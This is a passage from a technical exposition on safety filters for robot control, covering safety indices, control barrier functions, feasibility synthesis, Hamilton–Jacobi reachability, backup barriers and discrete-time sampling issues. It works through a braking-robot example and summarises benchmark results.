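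Now take n = 1, k = 0.5 and σ = 0 for the braking robot, so that φ = 0.5 − d + 0.5v. At its full speed of 2 m/s, φ is negative at every distance above 1.5 m, and until then the robot may do whatever the policy proposes. At 1.5 m φ reaches zero and the condition takes effect. Since φ̇ = v + 0.5u, it becomes

u ≤ −2v − 2η

At 2 m/s the right-hand side is −4 − 2η. With η = 0 the robot must brake at its limit of 4 m/s². Any positive η requires more braking than the robot can produce (4.2 m/s² for η = 0.1), so the safe action set is empty. The index is at fault, because full braking from 1.5 m would stop the robot 1.0 m from the obstacle, with half a metre to spare. At 1 m/s the boundary is at 1.0 m and the required braking is 2 + 2η, which is within the robot's limit for η up to 1.

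A different exponent would not necessarily help. With n = 2 and k = 1, the boundary at full speed is again at 1.5 m, but φ̇ = 2dv + u, so even η = 0 requires braking at 6 m/s². With n = 1, a somewhat larger k solves the problem but requires a greater distance.

### Sudden and gradual intervention

Zhao and colleagues write both methods as one inequality:

φ̇ ≤ −η(φ)

where η(φ) is now a function that never decreases and is at least zero at φ = 0. A barrier function with a linear α has η(φ) = λφ. The safe set algorithm uses the constant η for φ ≥ 0 and minus infinity for φ < 0, which amounts to no limit.

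We can compare the two rules by applying them to the same index, φ = 0.5 − d + 0.5v, which is the high-order barrier function ψ₁ with p₁ = 2, apart from sign and scale. The policy again proposes to hold the speed at 2 m/s.

| Rule | Braking starts at | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier, λ = 1 | 3.5 m | 1.0 m/s² |
| Barrier, λ = 2 | 2.5 m | about 1.5 m/s² |
| Barrier, λ = 4 | 2.0 m | 2.0 m/s² |
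| Safe set algorithm, η = 0 | 1.5 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| Safe set algorithm, η > 0 | 1.5 m | more than 4 m/s², not available |

The safe set algorithm leaves the policy unrestricted for the longest time, but the robot then has to stop suddenly. Exactly at the boundary, the barrier condition allows φ to stay constant, whereas the safe set algorithm requires it to fall. This stricter requirement leaves no safe actions in the last row, but it helps the robot recover from outside the safe set. Starting from φ = 0.2 with strong enough brakes, η = 0.5 brings φ to zero in at most 0.4 seconds, whereas a barrier with λ = 2 only guarantees that φ is below 0.09 by then.

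A positive η also makes the action jump. With k = 0.75 and η = 0.5, the robot reaches the boundary at 2.0 m and must brake at 3.3 m/s², which is within its limits. Once φ drops below zero, the condition no longer applies, and the robot follows the policy's constant speed until φ returns to zero. A controller that runs at fixed intervals will alternate between holding a constant speed and braking hard. The invariance theorem for barrier functions assumes a Lipschitz continuous controller, so it doesn't cover this switching rule.

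### What the 2019 benchmark measured

Wei and Liu compared these two rules with several others. They split the action into a part along L, the only part that affects φ̇, and a perpendicular part left for the task. In their simplest forms, all the methods change only the part along L, but they differ in when and how much they change it. Two older methods, the potential field method and the sliding mode algorithm, add a correction of preset strength once φ reaches zero. Wei and Liu also proposed a hybrid, the sublevel safe set algorithm, which leaves the action unchanged while φ is negative and requires φ̇ ≤ −λφ once φ reaches zero.

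They tested the methods on four simulated robots: a ball, a wheeled robot that steers like a unicycle, a two-jointed SCARA arm, and an arm with four degrees of freedom. Each method ran in the same 40 scenarios of 30 seconds, in which the robot and a simulated person moved towards a series of goals. The person's movements came from a model trained on three volunteers and did not respond to the robot. The scores below count the goals each method reached with its best collision-free settings, and a dash marks a method that collided.

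| Method | Ball | Unicycle | SCARA | Four-joint arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sublevel safe set | 7.23 | 3.13 | 0.96 | 5.23 |
| Barrier function | 6.07 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 2.53 |
| Safe set algorithm | 5.17 | 2.37 | – | 4.53 |
| Sliding mode | 5.37 | 3.23 | 0.39 | 5.83 |
| Potential field | 2.50 | – | 0.03 | 4.10 |

The barrier function did better than the safe set algorithm on three robots and much worse on the fourth. Wei and Liu attribute the difference to the settings. With cautious settings, both methods intervene often, and the barrier function's small corrections reduce performance less than the safe set algorithm's uniformly strong ones. With less cautious settings, the safe set algorithm rarely intervenes, while the barrier function keeps adjusting the action even when the robot is far from danger. The hybrid beat both on every robot, though the older sliding mode algorithm beat the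 hybrid on two.

These results are a reasonable guide to how the rules behave when any action is available. Wei and Liu assumed unlimited actions, so their benchmark could not reproduce the braking robot's problem, an empty safe action set. It also had only one moving obstacle at a time. In *SPARK*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that humanoid robots still lacked standard tasks for comparing safety methods, and built a benchmark in which users can swap the safety filter without changing the policy.

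### A humanoid with hundreds of constraints

Chen, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments*, applied the switching rule to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They treated joint velocities as the action and assumed that the motors track them accurately. The action then appears in φ̇₀, so the index needs no derivatives and is φ = d_min − d, with η = 0.5. They covered the robot with 19 spheres and gave each sphere-obstacle pair its own index, with a minimum distance of 5 cm. Fifty obstacles make 950 pairs, and they added another 29 to keep the robot from hitting itself. The switching rule is convenient here because only pairs that are already too close impose a condition.

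A single index for the closest pair would be simpler, but moving one link away from its obstacle can push another link into a different obstacle. With many indices, the conditions can contradict each other. When a wrist is between two shelf boards with less than 5 cm of total clearance, one condition requires it to move up at 0.5 m/s or faster and the other requires it to move down at least as fast, so no velocity satisfies both, even though the wrist could slide out sideways. Conflicts also arise when an arm's posture limits how fast the hand can retreat, and sometimes a collision is unavoidable.

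Chen, Sun and Liu therefore gave up the guarantee and looked for the smallest violation of the conditions. Their method first computes the smallest total relaxation that lets some action satisfy all the conditions. It then picks the action closest to the proposed one under the relaxed conditions. A simpler alternative minimises the relaxation and the distance from the proposed action together, with a weight between them, which allows it to trade safety for progress towards the goal.

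They compared these methods on eight simulated tasks of 2,000 steps each. The unmodified safe set algorithm, which passed the proposal through whenever it found no solution, violated the conditions heavily. The two-stage method kept violations lowest, and the weighted version matched it only with weights tuned for each task. The unmodified algorithm often had the highest share of solvable steps because the simulation had physical contact switched off, so the robot's arms swung through obstacles into open space, where few conditions applied.

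On the real robot, an operator wearing a headset guided both arms inside a cabinet while the two-stage filter blocked movements that would have caused collisions. However, the filter relaxes a condition on the rate φ̇, and minimizing the violation of that condition does not necessarily minimize intrusion into the 5 cm margin.

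## Designing a barrier that always leaves a safe action

The humanoid's filter had to relax its conditions because sometimes no action met them all. For simpler machines, a designer can try to choose the index so that this never happens. A safety index is feasible if

for every x with φ(x) ≥ 0, the minimum of φ̇(x, u) over all u in U is at most −η

The definition of a control barrier function already includes such a requirement, with the signs reversed. Checking the best action in each state is enough, because if that action fails, all the others fail too.

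Finding the best action in a single state is easy. With control-affine dynamics, φ̇ is the sum of a part that does not depend on the action and one term for each action component. If each component has its own limits, the best action sets each one to whichever limit makes φ̇ lower. For the braking robot this is always u = −4. The hard part is making the condition hold for every x. *Safety Index Synthesis via Sum-of-Squares Programming* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2022) describes index design as a problem with infinitely many constraints, one for each state on the boundary φ = 0.

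### Why sampled states are not enough

For the braking robot with φ = 0.5 − d + kv and η = 0, the condition is u ≤ −v/k. With k = 0.49, the robot would need more than its 4 m/s² of braking at any speed above 1.96 m/s, so the index is infeasible for 2 percent of all speeds. A test at 100 random speeds has a 13 percent chance of missing all the infeasible ones, but a policy rewarded for arriving early will spend much of its time at those speeds.

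Checking the condition on a regular grid can prove that it holds between grid points if the best achievable φ̇ changes slowly from state to state. Suppose it changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every grid point satisfies the condition with a margin of at least m. Then every state within m/L of a grid point also satisfies it. However, the least cautious designs have no margin. With k = 0.5 and η = 0, full braking at 2 m/s satisfies the condition exactly, so no grid is fine enough for this proof.

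The number of grid points is a bigger obstacle. At 100 values per state variable, the braking robot needs 10,000 points and a machine with six state variables needs 10¹². A 14-joint arm has an angle and a speed for each joint, so its 28 state variables would require 10⁵⁶ points. Zhao and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method that searches for index parameters with an evolutionary algorithm and tests them on a grid.

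### A design rule for robots on a plane

For some machines, one can find the worst state by hand. Zhao and colleagues do this in their paper on the implicit safe set algorithm, for a robot that avoids round obstacles on a plane and uses the collision index φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − kḋ. Let v be the robot's speed relative to the obstacle, at most v_max, and let θ be the angle between its heading and the direction to the obstacle. The action sets the acceleration a, which can go down to a_min < 0, and the rate w at which θ changes. The distance then follows

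ḋ = −v cos θ, d̈ = −a cos θ + vw sin θ

and the index changes at the rate

φ̇ = n dⁿ⁻¹ v cos θ + k(a cos θ − vw sin θ)

The rule sets η = 0, so some action must make φ̇ zero or negative. If the robot is standing still or not approaching the obstacle, a = w = 0 does so. If it is approaching, v cos θ is positive, and dividing by kv cos θ turns the requirement into

−a/v + w tan θ ≥ n dⁿ⁻¹/k

The best action is to brake fully and turn away. Now look for the state in which this helps least. Turning has no effect when the robot heads straight for the obstacle, because tan θ = 0. Braking contributes −a_min/v, which is smallest at v = v_max. The right-hand side is largest at the greatest distance where the condition still applies, which is the boundary φ = 0. There, dⁿ = σ + d_minⁿ + kv cos θ, and this distance is also greatest for a robot heading straight for the obstacle at top speed. All the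 worst cases therefore coincide in one state, and substituting it gives the rule:

n(σ + d_minⁿ + k·v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ −a_min/v_max

The step that picks the greatest distance requires n ≥ 1. For smaller exponents, n dⁿ⁻¹ grows as the robot gets closer.

For the braking robot, −a_min/v_max is 4/2 = 2. With σ close to zero, the rule for n = 1 becomes 1/k ≤ 2, so k must be at least 0.5. For n = 2, it becomes √(0.25 + 2k) ≤ k, so k must be at least 1 + √1.25, or about 2.12.

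| Protected set | Smallest k | Intervention at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Index with n = 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 m |
| Index with n = 2 | about 2.12 | about 2.12 m |
| Largest control invariant set | – | 1.0 m |

The shape of the boundary explains the difference. On a plot of distance against speed, a robot under full braking follows a curve whose slope is v/4, which reaches 0.5 at top speed. For braking to keep the robot on the safe side, the boundary must be at least as steep as this curve wherever they meet. With n = 1 the boundary is a straight line, so its slope is 0.5 at every speed, although only the top speed requires it. At top speed, this boundary reserves v_max²/|a_min| metres, twice the stopping distance. With n = 2 the boundary is steep at low speeds and flattens out at high speeds, the opposite of what braking requires. With n = ½ it gets steeper as speed increases. If k = 0.22, the boundary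 at 2 m/s is at 1.32 m, and a robot on the boundary can always brake hard enough. But a robot 0.5 m from the obstacle at 2 m/s would have to brake at more than 6 m/s², which exceeds its limit of 4 m/s², so this index is feasible on the boundary but not everywhere beyond it.

The rule assumes that the robot can produce every combination of acceleration and turning within the stated limits, in every state. A robot that cannot reverse fails this assumption when a person walks up to it, because once it has stopped it cannot slow the approach any further. The rule also assumes that at most one obstacle has φ ≥ 0 at a time and that the time between decisions is negligible. A controller with non-negligible time steps needs a different rule. Because η = 0, the rule does not guarantee that a robot outside the protected set will return to it.

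Zhao and colleagues also compared indices in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. At one randomly chosen state with φ > 0, they mapped which combinations of driving and turning commands would lower each index. No combination lowered the index based on distance alone, σ + d_min − d. Some lowered the index with n = 2 and a velocity term, and the set of safe actions grew with k. This proves that the distance-only index is infeasible, but a single state can't establish that the other index is feasible everywhere.

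They then trained policies with different values of k on a navigation task with four hazards, and the return fell as k grew. For the braking robot with n = 1, raising k from 0.5 to 1 halves the braking required at full speed, from 4 m/s² to 2 m/s², but the robot must then start braking at 2.5 m. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the best k is the smallest one that leaves a safe action in every state.

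### Proof by sums of squares

When a machine's worst state is not obvious, a computer can search for a proof that the safety index is feasible. The 2022 paper by Zhao and colleagues starts from the refute set, which contains every state that would disprove feasibility, so the index is feasible if this set is empty.

For the braking robot with n = 1, full braking gives φ̇ = v − 4k. The paper requires φ̇ < 0 on the boundary, so a counterexample must satisfy v − 4k ≥ 0 and, because of the speed limit, 2 − v ≥ 0. With k = 0.6 these conditions are v − 2.4 ≥ 0 and 2 − v ≥ 0. Their sum is −0.4 ≥ 0, which is impossible. The same argument can be written as an identity that holds for all v:

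2.5(v − 2.4) + 2.5(2 − v) + 1 = 0

A counterexample would make both brackets non-negative and the left-hand side at least 1. For other values of k, both multipliers are 1/(4k − 2), which grows without limit as k approaches 0.5. No such identity exists at k = 0.5, because full braking at 2 m/s only makes φ̇ zero.

The Positivstellensatz, a theorem from algebraic geometry, says that such an identity exists whenever a set of polynomial conditions has no solution. Let the conditions be γᵢ ≥ 0 and ζⱼ = 0. They have no common solution exactly when there are polynomials with

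p₀ + Σ pᵢγᵢ + (further terms with products of the γᵢ) + Σ qⱼζⱼ + 1 = 0

where the qⱼ can be any polynomials and all the other multipliers are sums of squares. A sum of squares, such as (x − 1)² + y², is never negative. At a common solution, every term before the final 1 would therefore be zero or positive, and the total could not be zero.

Zhao and colleagues search for the index parameters and the multipliers together. To keep the search manageable, they allow only constant multipliers, which must be non-negative for the γᵢ. The identity then determines p₀, which must be a sum of squares. They write p₀ as yᵀQy, where y lists the number 1, the variables and their products, and Q is a symmetric matrix. If Q is positive definite, p₀ is a sum of squares. A standard nonlinear optimisation solver can search for parameters that make Q positive definite. The search may miss valid indices because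 the multipliers are constants, but an exact solution is still a proof that the index is valid.

Sines and cosines are not polynomials, but one can replace sin θ and cos θ with new variables x and y and add the condition x² + y² = 1. For example, suppose an arm with one joint at angle θ must keep cos θ ≤ 0.5, and its safety index is cos θ − 0.5 − k sin θ · θ̇. After the replacement, all the conditions on the index are polynomial in x, y and θ̇.

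Whether an action component's best value is its upper or lower limit depends on the sign of its coefficient, and each combination of signs needs its own refute set. A machine with m action components can therefore need up to 2ᵐ refute sets, or 16,384 for 14 joints. In their experiments with robot arms, Zhao and colleagues kept the joint angles between 60 and 120 degrees. This fixed every sign in advance, so the experiments did not test the method with the full number of sets.

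The tests used planar arms whose tip had to stay clear of a wall, with joint accelerations limited to ±1. For each arm, the solver ran from 1,000 random starting points.

| Joints | Average computing time | Runs that found a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 s | 99.5% |
| 4 | 0.18 s | 95.6% |
| 6 | 0.20 s | 92.2% |
| 10 | 0.30 s | 91.6% |
| 14 | 0.42 s | 34.7% |

A failed run does not show that no valid index exists. With a 34.7 percent success rate, a designer needs about three attempts on average. To check the indices, Zhao and colleagues simulated arms from random starting states for 2,000 steps, always proposing the most dangerous action. The filter always found a safe action. This supports the indices but adds nothing to the proof, because it is another test on samples.

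The solver's results in a second experiment can be compared with the planar rule. For a wheeled vehicle with speed and acceleration limits of 1, the rule with n = 1 requires k ≥ 1, and the smallest k the solver found in 1,000 runs was 1.0001. The method requires a safe action only on the boundary and within the machine's limits, so it can accept less cautious indices than older sum-of-squares methods, which require a safe action in every conceivable state.

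### Changing limits and changing machines

Action limits often depend on the state. For example, a four-legged robot can accelerate from a standstill but not at top speed. In *Safety Index Synthesis with State-dependent Control Space*, Chen and colleagues let the limits vary with the state and require φ̇ < −η wherever φ ≥ 0, so that the robot also returns to the protected set if it is outside.

The test vehicle could switch to any speed between −1 and 1 m/s within one time step of 0.01 s. It could therefore brake at up to 200 m/s², about 20 times the acceleration of gravity, which makes the problem much easier than for most real vehicles. In all ten repetitions, the solver found k = 0.01. The computation took about 25 seconds on average according to this paper, but a later paper by the same group reports more than 10 minutes. The amount of computation grows exponentially with both the number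 of action components and the number of constraints that describe the state space.

The claim that this index is feasible everywhere cannot be exactly right. Consider a vehicle that stands still, side-on to the obstacle and closer than the minimum distance. Both v and cos θ are zero, so

φ̇ = v cos θ + ka cos θ − kvw sin θ = 0

for every action, while the condition requires φ̇ to be below −0.001. With k = 0.01, the condition fails only when the heading is within about 0.06 degrees of side-on and the speed is at most 0.1 m/s, so simulations with random starting states would almost never reveal it. The vehicle can still escape by turning first and driving away afterwards, but the proof does not cover this. (The discrete-time rule of Zhao and colleagues makes η proportional to |cos θ|, so it demands no immediate decrease in this position.)

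A machine can also change while it is running. If a wet floor halves the braking robot's deceleration to 2 m/s², the smallest valid k for n = 1 rises from 0.5 to 1. In *Real-time Safety Index Adaptation*, Chen and colleagues adjust the existing index instead of designing a new one. A change in the machine changes the entries of Q, which may then no longer be positive semidefinite. A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when all its principal minors, the determinants of the submatrices formed by keeping the same selection of rows and columns, are non-negative. The method repeatedly finds the lowest of these determinants and moves k and the multipliers in the direction that raises it. Each step is fast because its formulas can be prepared in advance.

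Chen and colleagues tried this on a simulated two-joint arm whose motors became weaker. Without adaptation, the arm approached the wall so fast in one run that no safe action remained. With adaptation, some action satisfied the safety condition at all 1,000 sampled states for each weakened arm, and adjusting the index was always faster than fully redesigning it. The controller keeps using the old index while the new one is computed, and the paper gives no guarantee for this period or for how quickly the method converges. The method also assumes that the controller can observe the change directly.

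### Tuning the index together with the policy

Both the planar rule and the polynomial method require equations or at least known limits, but reinforcement learning can tune an index from experience. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proposes training the policy with a Lagrangian method under the constraint that the index must fall when required, and adjusting its parameters so that the index rises less often. Zhao and colleagues object that the index is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, and only under strong assumptions.

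If φ rises when the braking robot is moving at 2 m/s with k = 0.45, either the policy brakes too gently or the index requires more braking than the robot can deliver. Here the problem is the index, which requires 4.4 m/s². Raising k would fix it, but the policy could also learn to stay below 1.8 m/s, where k = 0.45 is feasible. Training would then show no further increases in φ, although the index would still fail if a different policy or an outside push brought the robot to 2 m/s. An index tuned in this way is therefore a candidate barrier that still needs a proof, as is a barrier represented by a neural network.

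### The Hamilton–Jacobi value function

The methods so far choose the form of the index first and then look for parameters that make it feasible. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead computes the function directly from the user's rule, as the worst future margin V(x) under the best possible actions. In discrete time, one can start with V equal to the present margin and repeatedly apply

V(x) ← the smaller of the margin at x and the largest V that any action can reach in one step

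For the braking robot at 0.8 m and 2 m/s, with steps of 0.1 s, V starts at 0.3 m. It falls to 0.12 m after one round and −0.02 m after two, then settles at −0.2 m after five.

The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest control invariant set, so no other barrier can keep more states safe. A safe action also always exists in this set. Under the best policy, the worst future margin never shrinks, so V does not decrease. Where V has a gradient, the best action therefore satisfies V̇ ≥ 0, which is stricter than the barrier condition inside the set.

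The drawback is that this computation runs on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Yun and colleagues used 201 × 121 × 201 points, about 4.9 million, just to evaluate policies for a vehicle with three state variables. Their quadrotor, a four-rotor drone with ten state variables, would need about 10²³ points at 200 per variable. Zhao and colleagues note the same exponential growth for control barrier-value functions, which combine value functions with the barrier condition and also handle action limits and disturbances.

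### Backup barriers

A backup barrier avoids the grid by predicting the future under one fixed backup policy, such as full braking, instead of searching for the best possible future. The designer needs a time horizon T and a small base set of states within which a known controller can keep the system forever. A state is protected if the backup policy would bring the system into the base set within T seconds without breaking the user's rule. The barrier value h is the smallest margin to a rule violation along this predicted trajectory or, if smaller, the margin to the edge of the base set at the end.

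For the braking robot, let the base set contain all allowed states at rest. With full braking as the backup policy and T = 0.5 s, the smallest margin to the obstacle while braking is d − 0.5 − v²/8, so the protected set is as large as possible. If the backup policy brakes at only 2 m/s² and T is 1 s, the set shrinks to that of the robot with the tray of drinks. With full braking but T = 0.3 s, the set contains no speed above 1.2 m/s, because the robot cannot stop from a higher speed within 0.3 s.

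A safe action always exists because the backup policy's own action is safe. The filter may choose any other action that keeps a safe retreat possible. To find these actions, it simulates the backup trajectory at every decision and computes how a small change in the current state would shift each point on the trajectory. Each point gives one linear condition on the action, and a quadratic program can find an action that satisfies them all.

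A poor backup policy protects only a small set of states, so Yun and colleagues train the policy by reinforcement learning. Near an equilibrium, a linear controller keeps the system within a base set that standard methods can certify. Outside that set, a learned policy receives a reward of βᴺ, with β between 0 and 1, if it reaches the base set safely in N steps, and nothing if it violates the safety constraint first. It therefore learns to reach the base set safely whenever it can, and as quickly as possible. The policy network needs no separate proof, because a state counts as protected only if the simulated trajectory from it reaches the base set safely. A bad network shrinks the protected set but does not make it unsafe, provided that the model used for the simulation is accurate.

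Yun and colleagues compared the learned backup policy with a hand-designed one in two simulations. A wheeled vehicle had to follow a winding path while staying within 1.8 m of the centre of its lane. The share of the tested region from which it could recover was 0.33 with the learned policy and 0.23 with the hand-designed one. In a separate study with a longer horizon, the protected set covered 98.18 percent of the largest control invariant set, computed numerically by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. They made this comparison only on a cross-section at 5 m/s, so it provides little evidence about other speeds or machines with more state variables.

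The ten-dimensional quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop under a 3 m ceiling. No comparison with the largest set was available for this task, but the learned backup policy could recover from 84 percent of the relevant states, compared with 60 percent for the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, the share rose from 35.5 percent with the hand-designed policy to 69.3 percent with the learned one. The larger set also improved the task policies trained on top of it, reducing the vehicle's sideways tracking error from 0.97 to 0.53 m and the quadrotor's position error from 1.34 to 0.59 m. All 10,000 evaluation episodes per task stayed within the limits with either backup policy. Training the learned backup policy took 14 minutes for the vehicle and 40 minutes for the quadrotor on one graphics processor.

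Yun and colleagues train the backup policy in simulation, where it may break the rule but then receives no reward. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2025) aims to avoid violations during this training as well. Its framework starts with several existing backup policies, which already protect a set of states. While these policies keep the system safe, model-free reinforcement learning trains an additional one. Adding it enlarges the protected set, so the system can explore more states without leaving the safe set. Rabiee and Safari demonstrated the method on an inverted pendulum, a much smaller problem than the quadrotor.

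### Obstacles that are safe only one at a time

The car between two other vehicles faced conditions that no single action could meet. Such conflicts can arise even if the index for each obstacle is feasible on its own. Put the braking robot in a corridor with a wall ahead at distance d₁ and a cart behind it at distance d₂. The cart follows at a constant 2 m/s and does not stop. The robot must stay at least 0.5 m from both, and it can now also accelerate at up to 4 m/s². With n = 1 and k = 0.5, the two indices are

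φ₁ = 0.5 − d₁ + 0.5v

φ₂ = 0.5 − d₂ + 0.5(2 − v)

When φ₁ reaches zero, the robot must satisfy u ≤ −2v, which its brakes can always achieve. When φ₂ reaches zero, it must satisfy u ≥ 2(2 − v), which its motor can always achieve. The robot could stop before the wall if there were no cart, and it could speed up to 2 m/s and stay ahead of the cart forever if there were no wall.

Now suppose that the robot drives at 1 m/s with the wall 1 m ahead and the cart 1 m behind. Both indices are zero. The wall requires u ≤ −2 and the cart requires u ≥ 2, so no action satisfies both. The sum d₁ + d₂ is 2 m and shrinks at 2 m/s whatever the robot does. After half a second it falls below the 1 m that the two rules together require, so the robot will break at least one of them. A tenth of a second before the starting state, at the same speeds, both indices were −0.1 and gave no warning.

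Each index allows a control invariant set of states, but the states allowed by both may not form a control invariant set. Using the larger of φ₁ and φ₂ as a single index doesn't help, because it allows the same states. If the corridor has a side door, the robot has to leave through it while both indices are still negative, but neither index contains any information about the door.

Zhao and colleagues exclude such cases from their planar rule by assuming that obstacles are sparse. Chen and colleagues consider only the closest obstacle in their state-dependent method and leave handling obstacles jointly to future work. A Hamilton–Jacobi value function can include all obstacles if the grid contains their positions, but this adds dimensions. A backup barrier can include them by checking every rule along the same predicted trajectory, so one manoeuvre has to be safe with respect to all obstacles.

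Yun and colleagues tested this by adding two side walls to the quadrotor's ceiling, leaving a passage 2 m wide. They redesigned the base set and retrained the policies. The number of linear conditions per decision rose from 110 to 312, while the time per decision rose by about a third, to 0.82 milliseconds. All 10,000 evaluation episodes stayed within the three limits, although the position error increased from 0.59 to 0.74 m. The walls and ceiling did not move, so the experiment does not cover a case like the cart's, where the backup policy would also need a prediction of what the other vehicle will do.

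## Discrete time steps and safety between samples

The invariance proofs for barrier functions and for the planar index rule assume that the controller can change its action at every instant. A digital controller instead measures the state, computes an action and holds it until the next measurement, a scheme called zero-order hold. If the braking robot's controller runs ten times a second, the robot covers 0.2 m at full speed before it can react to anything new. Usevitch, Paredes Salazar and Goel (2025) note in *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* that most formulations of barrier functions still use continuous time, although attention has recently moved to discrete time.

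Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, extended barrier functions to systems that move in steps. The condition in common use is

h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) h(xₜ), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

Here γ is not the discount factor but the largest share of the margin that the system may lose in one step. Because 1 − γ is not negative, we can apply the condition repeatedly. Two steps give h(x₂) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x₁) ≥ (1 − γ)²h(x₀), and by induction

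h(xₜ) ≥ (1 − γ)ᵗ h(x₀)

A system that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore has h ≥ 0 at every later sample. With γ = 0.2 and ten steps per second, a margin of 0.5 is at least 0.05 after one second, compared with 0.07 under the continuous-time condition with a = 2. The two bounds agree if γ = 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 0.18. With γ = 1, the condition only requires the next state to be in the protected set. A larger γ would make the right-hand side negative for a safe state and so permit a violation.

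This proof is simpler than its continuous-time counterpart. It uses no derivatives, so it still holds when h has kinks or the action jumps suddenly. But it assumes that a suitable action exists at every step, and this can fail for the braking robot under the user's rule h = d − 0.5, with γ = 1 and steps of 0.1 s. At 0.7 m and 2 m/s, full braking brings the robot to 0.52 m, which satisfies the condition. But the robot is still moving at 1.6 m/s, so even full braking leaves it at 0.38 m one step later, below the 0.5 m limit. The rule has relative degree two in continuous time. In discrete time the action affects h within a single step, but only by 2 cm, which is far too little to stop the robot in time.

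### Curved sets of safe actions

In continuous time, the barrier condition is linear in the action because ḣ is. In discrete time, the condition uses the value of h at the next state, which depends on the action. If h is curved, the boundary of the safe action set is also curved, even when the next state is linear in the action.

In a simple example, the action u is the velocity of a point at position q, so the point's next position is q + Δt·u, where Δt is the length of a step. The point must stay out of a disc of radius 1 m centred at the origin. At (−1, 0), on the edge of the disc, and with Δt = 0.1 s, the velocity (0.2, 2) takes it to (−0.98, 0.2), just outside the disc. By symmetry, (0.2, −2) is also safe. Their average, (0.2, 0), takes the point to (−0.98, 0), which is 2 cm inside. A convex set contains the average of any two of its members, so the set of safe actions is not convex.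 The continuous-time condition at the same position requires only that the first component of u not be positive, so the velocities that satisfy it form a half-plane.

Agrawal and Sreenath accordingly found that the filter becomes a nonlinear program instead of a quadratic one. A general solver for nonlinear programs may return a safe action that is only locally optimal. Under certain conditions the filter is still a quadratic program with quadratic constraints, as when a point has to stay inside a disc, because ‖q + Δt·u‖ ≤ 1 describes a disc of velocities. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, report that many papers avoid the difficulty by assuming that h at the next state is concave in the action, which makes the safe action set convex. Obstacle avoidance often violates this assumption, as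 the example shows.

### A continuous-time filter with finite steps

Running the quadratic program, or its closed form, at every time step can fail to keep the system safe, as the example of the point that has to stay inside the unit disc shows. Let h = (1 − ‖q‖²)/2, which is close to the distance from the edge when the point is near it. With α(h) = ah, the continuous-time condition is q · u ≤ ah.

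Suppose the point is at (1, 0) and the policy outputs u = (0, 1), which moves it along the edge at 1 m/s. Both sides of the condition are zero, so the filter accepts the action. With continuous updates, the velocity would stay tangent to the edge and the point would circle forever. With a step of 0.1 s, the point moves in a straight line to (1, 0.1), which is √1.01 or about 1.005 m from the centre. It is now about 0.005 m outside the disc, although the action satisfied the condition.

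If the policy keeps proposing 1 m/s at right angles to the line from the centre, the excursion grows. Outside the disc the filter adds an inward velocity, and with a = 1 one step changes h to approximately

hₜ₊₁ = 0.9 hₜ − 0.005

Each step removes a tenth of the excess and adds another 0.005. The two effects balance at h = −0.05, where the point circles roughly 0.05 m outside the disc. A filter with the discrete-time condition would have changed the first action to about (−0.05, 0.995), which puts the point on the edge.

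The error can be bounded in general. Yang and colleagues, who use the closed form when training a humanoid's policy in simulation, prove that

h(xₜ) ≥ (1 − aΔt)ᵗ h(x₀) − μ/(aΔt)

where μ is the largest error that a linear approximation of h makes over one step. In the disc example μ is about 0.005 and aΔt is 0.1, so the theorem allows h to fall to −0.05, exactly where the point settles. The bound is therefore tight in this case. Since μ shrinks faster than Δt, the last term vanishes as the steps get shorter. Here it equals Δt/(2a), so steps of 0.01 s would reduce the excursion to about 0.005 m. A larger a also helps, up to a = 10, where aΔt reaches 1. Beyond that value the theorem no longer applies.

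The theorem covers only the single integrator, a system whose action is its velocity. It assumes that the controller is locally Lipschitz continuous and meets the continuous-time condition everywhere. It also assumes that the stepped system never leaves some compact (closed and bounded) set. In the example, a slightly larger disc works. For another system, finding this set is a separate invariance problem, though the set may be much larger than the protected one.

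Yang and colleagues conclude that continuous-time filters can be applied directly in reinforcement learning environments if the steps are short enough, and they give 0.01 s or less as typical. The theorem supports a slightly weaker claim, that violations at the sample times become small. A designer who wants no violations has to protect a smaller set, such as a disc of radius 0.94 m in the example with 0.1 s steps. The theorem also covers only a simplified model of a humanoid's motion, a single integrator, and not the legs and motors that have to follow that motion.

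### Between the samples

Even the discrete-time condition covers only the sampled states. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from the centre of a small obstacle and passes it in a straight line at 2 m/s. With time steps of 0.1 s, it moves 0.2 m per step. If a step starts and ends exactly 0.5 m from the centre, both samples satisfy the rule, but halfway between them the distance is √(0.5² − 0.1²), or about 0.49 m, which is 1 cm too close.

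Halving the step reduces the intrusion to about 2.5 mm. Alternatively, the designer can require a distance of at least 0.51 m at each sample, which keeps a robot moving in a straight line at this speed at least 0.5 m away between samples as well. Without such a correction, the error can be much larger for fast systems. A point on the edge of a disc of radius 1 m could move at 20 m/s straight through the centre and reach the opposite edge one step later, and this motion would also satisfy the discrete-time condition.

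The shape of the protected set also matters. A straight path between two points of a disc stays inside the disc, so a point that must remain in a disc and moves at constant velocity between samples needs no correction for the time between them. Yang and colleagues define safety only at the sample times, as do Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*. A policy could therefore have no recorded collisions in a simulator that checks once per step, yet still clip the corners of obstacles between steps on a real machine.

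### Margins for held actions

To guarantee safety at every moment, one can tighten the continuous-time condition at the samples by enough to cover whatever happens before the next one. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, compare several ways of doing this. With the signs of this section (they write h ≤ 0 for safe states), the condition becomes

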